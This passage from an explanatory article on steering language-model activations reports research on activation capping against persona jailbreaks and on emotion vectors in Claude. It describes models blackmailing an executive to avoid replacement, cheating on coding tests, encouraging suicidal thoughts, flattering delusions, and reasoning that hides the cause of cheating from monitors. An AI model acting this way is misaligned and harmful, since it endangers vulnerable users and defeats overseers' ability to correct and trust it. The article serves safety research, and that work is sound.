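Contrastive activation addition would add the same vector to both activations. A push of 2v would also move (3, −1) to (4.2, 0.6), but it would needlessly raise the component of (5, 5) from 7 to 9. It would also leave an activation with a component of −4 far below the boundary, since that activation needs a push of 7v. Conditional steering turns the intervention on or off for a whole prompt, while capping does so for each token and also adjusts the size of the push.

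The method's success depends on where the boundary lies. Lu and colleagues computed the component along the axis for 912,000 responses, some from the default assistant but most from models playing other characters, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the boundary. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the average for the assistant's own responses, which is surprisingly low given how many of the others came from models playing characters.

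In a post about the study, Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch intervention that leaves most behaviour unchanged. That may be true of behaviour, but the boundary is near the assistant's average, so many ordinary replies must fall somewhat below it, and capping probably makes small changes to them as well. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) instead records the range of values for two kinds of output and places a comparable limit midway between them.

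The best settings capped 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, all in the later part of each model; capping a single layer was not enough. Lu and colleagues report capping results for these two models but not for Gemma.

### The effect on harmful replies and general ability

The main safety test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each prompt assigned the model a character who would willingly help with something harmful. The jailbreaks produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the same kind of question without a character. A judge model labeled the replies as harmful or not, and its labels matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

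Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% according to the paper's text, but by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's post. The rates in *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, support the lower figure.

| Model | Layers capped | Harmful replies without capping | Harmful replies with capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 46 to 53 of 64 | 83% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 to 71 of 80 | 65% | 33% |

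Halving the rate is a large effect for an edit along one direction, but a third or more of the jailbreaks still worked. Even with capping, the model's behaviour under a jailbreak is far from its behaviour without one.

Capping did little or no harm on four benchmarks, which tested instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics (GSM8K) and emotional intelligence. Some scores rose, such as Qwen's on GSM8K (81% to 83%) and Llama's on emotional intelligence (83.1% to 84.1%). These gains are too small to mean much, because switching inference software lowered scores by 2% to 3% in a related experiment.

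The researchers also chose the layers and the boundary by comparing results on these same tests, which tends to overstate how well the chosen setting works. In both models, capping along the principal direction was less effective against jailbreaks than capping along the difference of means.

### Replaying long conversations

Lu and colleagues also tested capping on conversations that had gone wrong without a deliberate attack such as a jailbreak. They took several long conversations that had ended badly and replayed them with capping on, using the same user messages.

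In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged carefully at first but eventually told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real." With capping, it stayed measured about AI consciousness and did not encourage the delusion. In another, Qwen presented itself as the only companion an isolated user needed. The capped version still offered emotional support but suggested contact with other people.

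In the most serious case, Llama talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. Llama's position on the axis fell slowly over the conversation, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, it recognised the messages as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped replies were the best way to respond to someone at risk.

A fourth conversation began with a jailbreak that cast Qwen as a broker of inside information. Even without capping, ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back towards the assistant persona. It then refused a request about fake passports in half of the repeated runs. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

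These cases show what capping can do but not how often it works, because the researchers picked them as examples of failure. A real user who received the capped replies would also probably have written different messages afterwards.

### Limits of the study, and a cheaper rival

Lu and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. The list of characters is incomplete, simulated users may not behave like real ones, and traits as vague as a persona are hard to score. None of the three models was among the most capable, and none used extended reasoning before it answered. The assistant's character may not lie along a straight line, and some of it may be in the weights and never appear clearly in the activations. They describe using capping in commercial products as an open problem.

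Models may also drift more during coding than the 15-turn conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested long coding-agent sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long, and found drift in models from several companies. The drift mostly affected how the models described themselves and their writing style, and it varied considerably between models.

To counter drift, *ContextEcho* inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens once before the next request. This moved all 23 models tested back towards their usual assistant style. Because the test measured style rather than harm, it does not show that a reminder would prevent the harmful replies in Lu and colleagues' conversations. But the exchange needs no access to activations, so a developer should try it before building an axis.

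### Emotion vectors in Claude

Most steering experiments use small open models, but Anthropic can also edit the activations of its own models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, once the emotion should have become apparent, and subtracted the average over all the emotions (mean-centring on the grand mean). They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

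The vectors represent emotions as concepts, and the same vectors activate for the feelings of users and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this is not evidence either way about whether the model feels anything.

They tested the vectors in a scenario where Claude works as an email assistant called Alex. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. In a second test, Claude had to write a function that summed a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. It could admit that it couldn't do this, or cheat with a shortcut that passed the tests but gave wrong answers on other lists. The table shows how often Claude blackmailed the executive or cheated when the added vector was 5% as long as a typical activation.

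| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier, unreleased snapshot of the model. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, the released version rarely blackmails. The technical report gives a less reassuring reason: the final model too often recognises the scenario as a test. So its good behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do in a real company.

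A lower blackmail rate can also hide worse behaviour. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result.

In the blackmail test, steering towards desperation made the model's written reasoning frantic. In the coding task, the same steering made the model cheat more often, but its reasoning could still read as calm and methodical. Someone checking only the written reasoning could miss the cause, whereas a monitor on the activations might catch it. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using the vectors for such monitoring, with extra checks or an intervention when desperation rises sharply.

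Steering every reply towards "calm" would be a poor substitute for such a monitor. Steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. Without steering, Claude politely disagreed with a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters. With strong steering towards "loving", it told the user that the ability was a gift.

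Capping could in principle avoid some of these side effects. Replacing the minimum in the capping formula with a maximum turns the lower limit into an upper one, which could reduce desperation when it spikes and leave calmer replies unchanged. But the emotion experiments steered by a constant amount, so it is still unknown whether a limit would prevent blackmail or cheating with fewer side effects.
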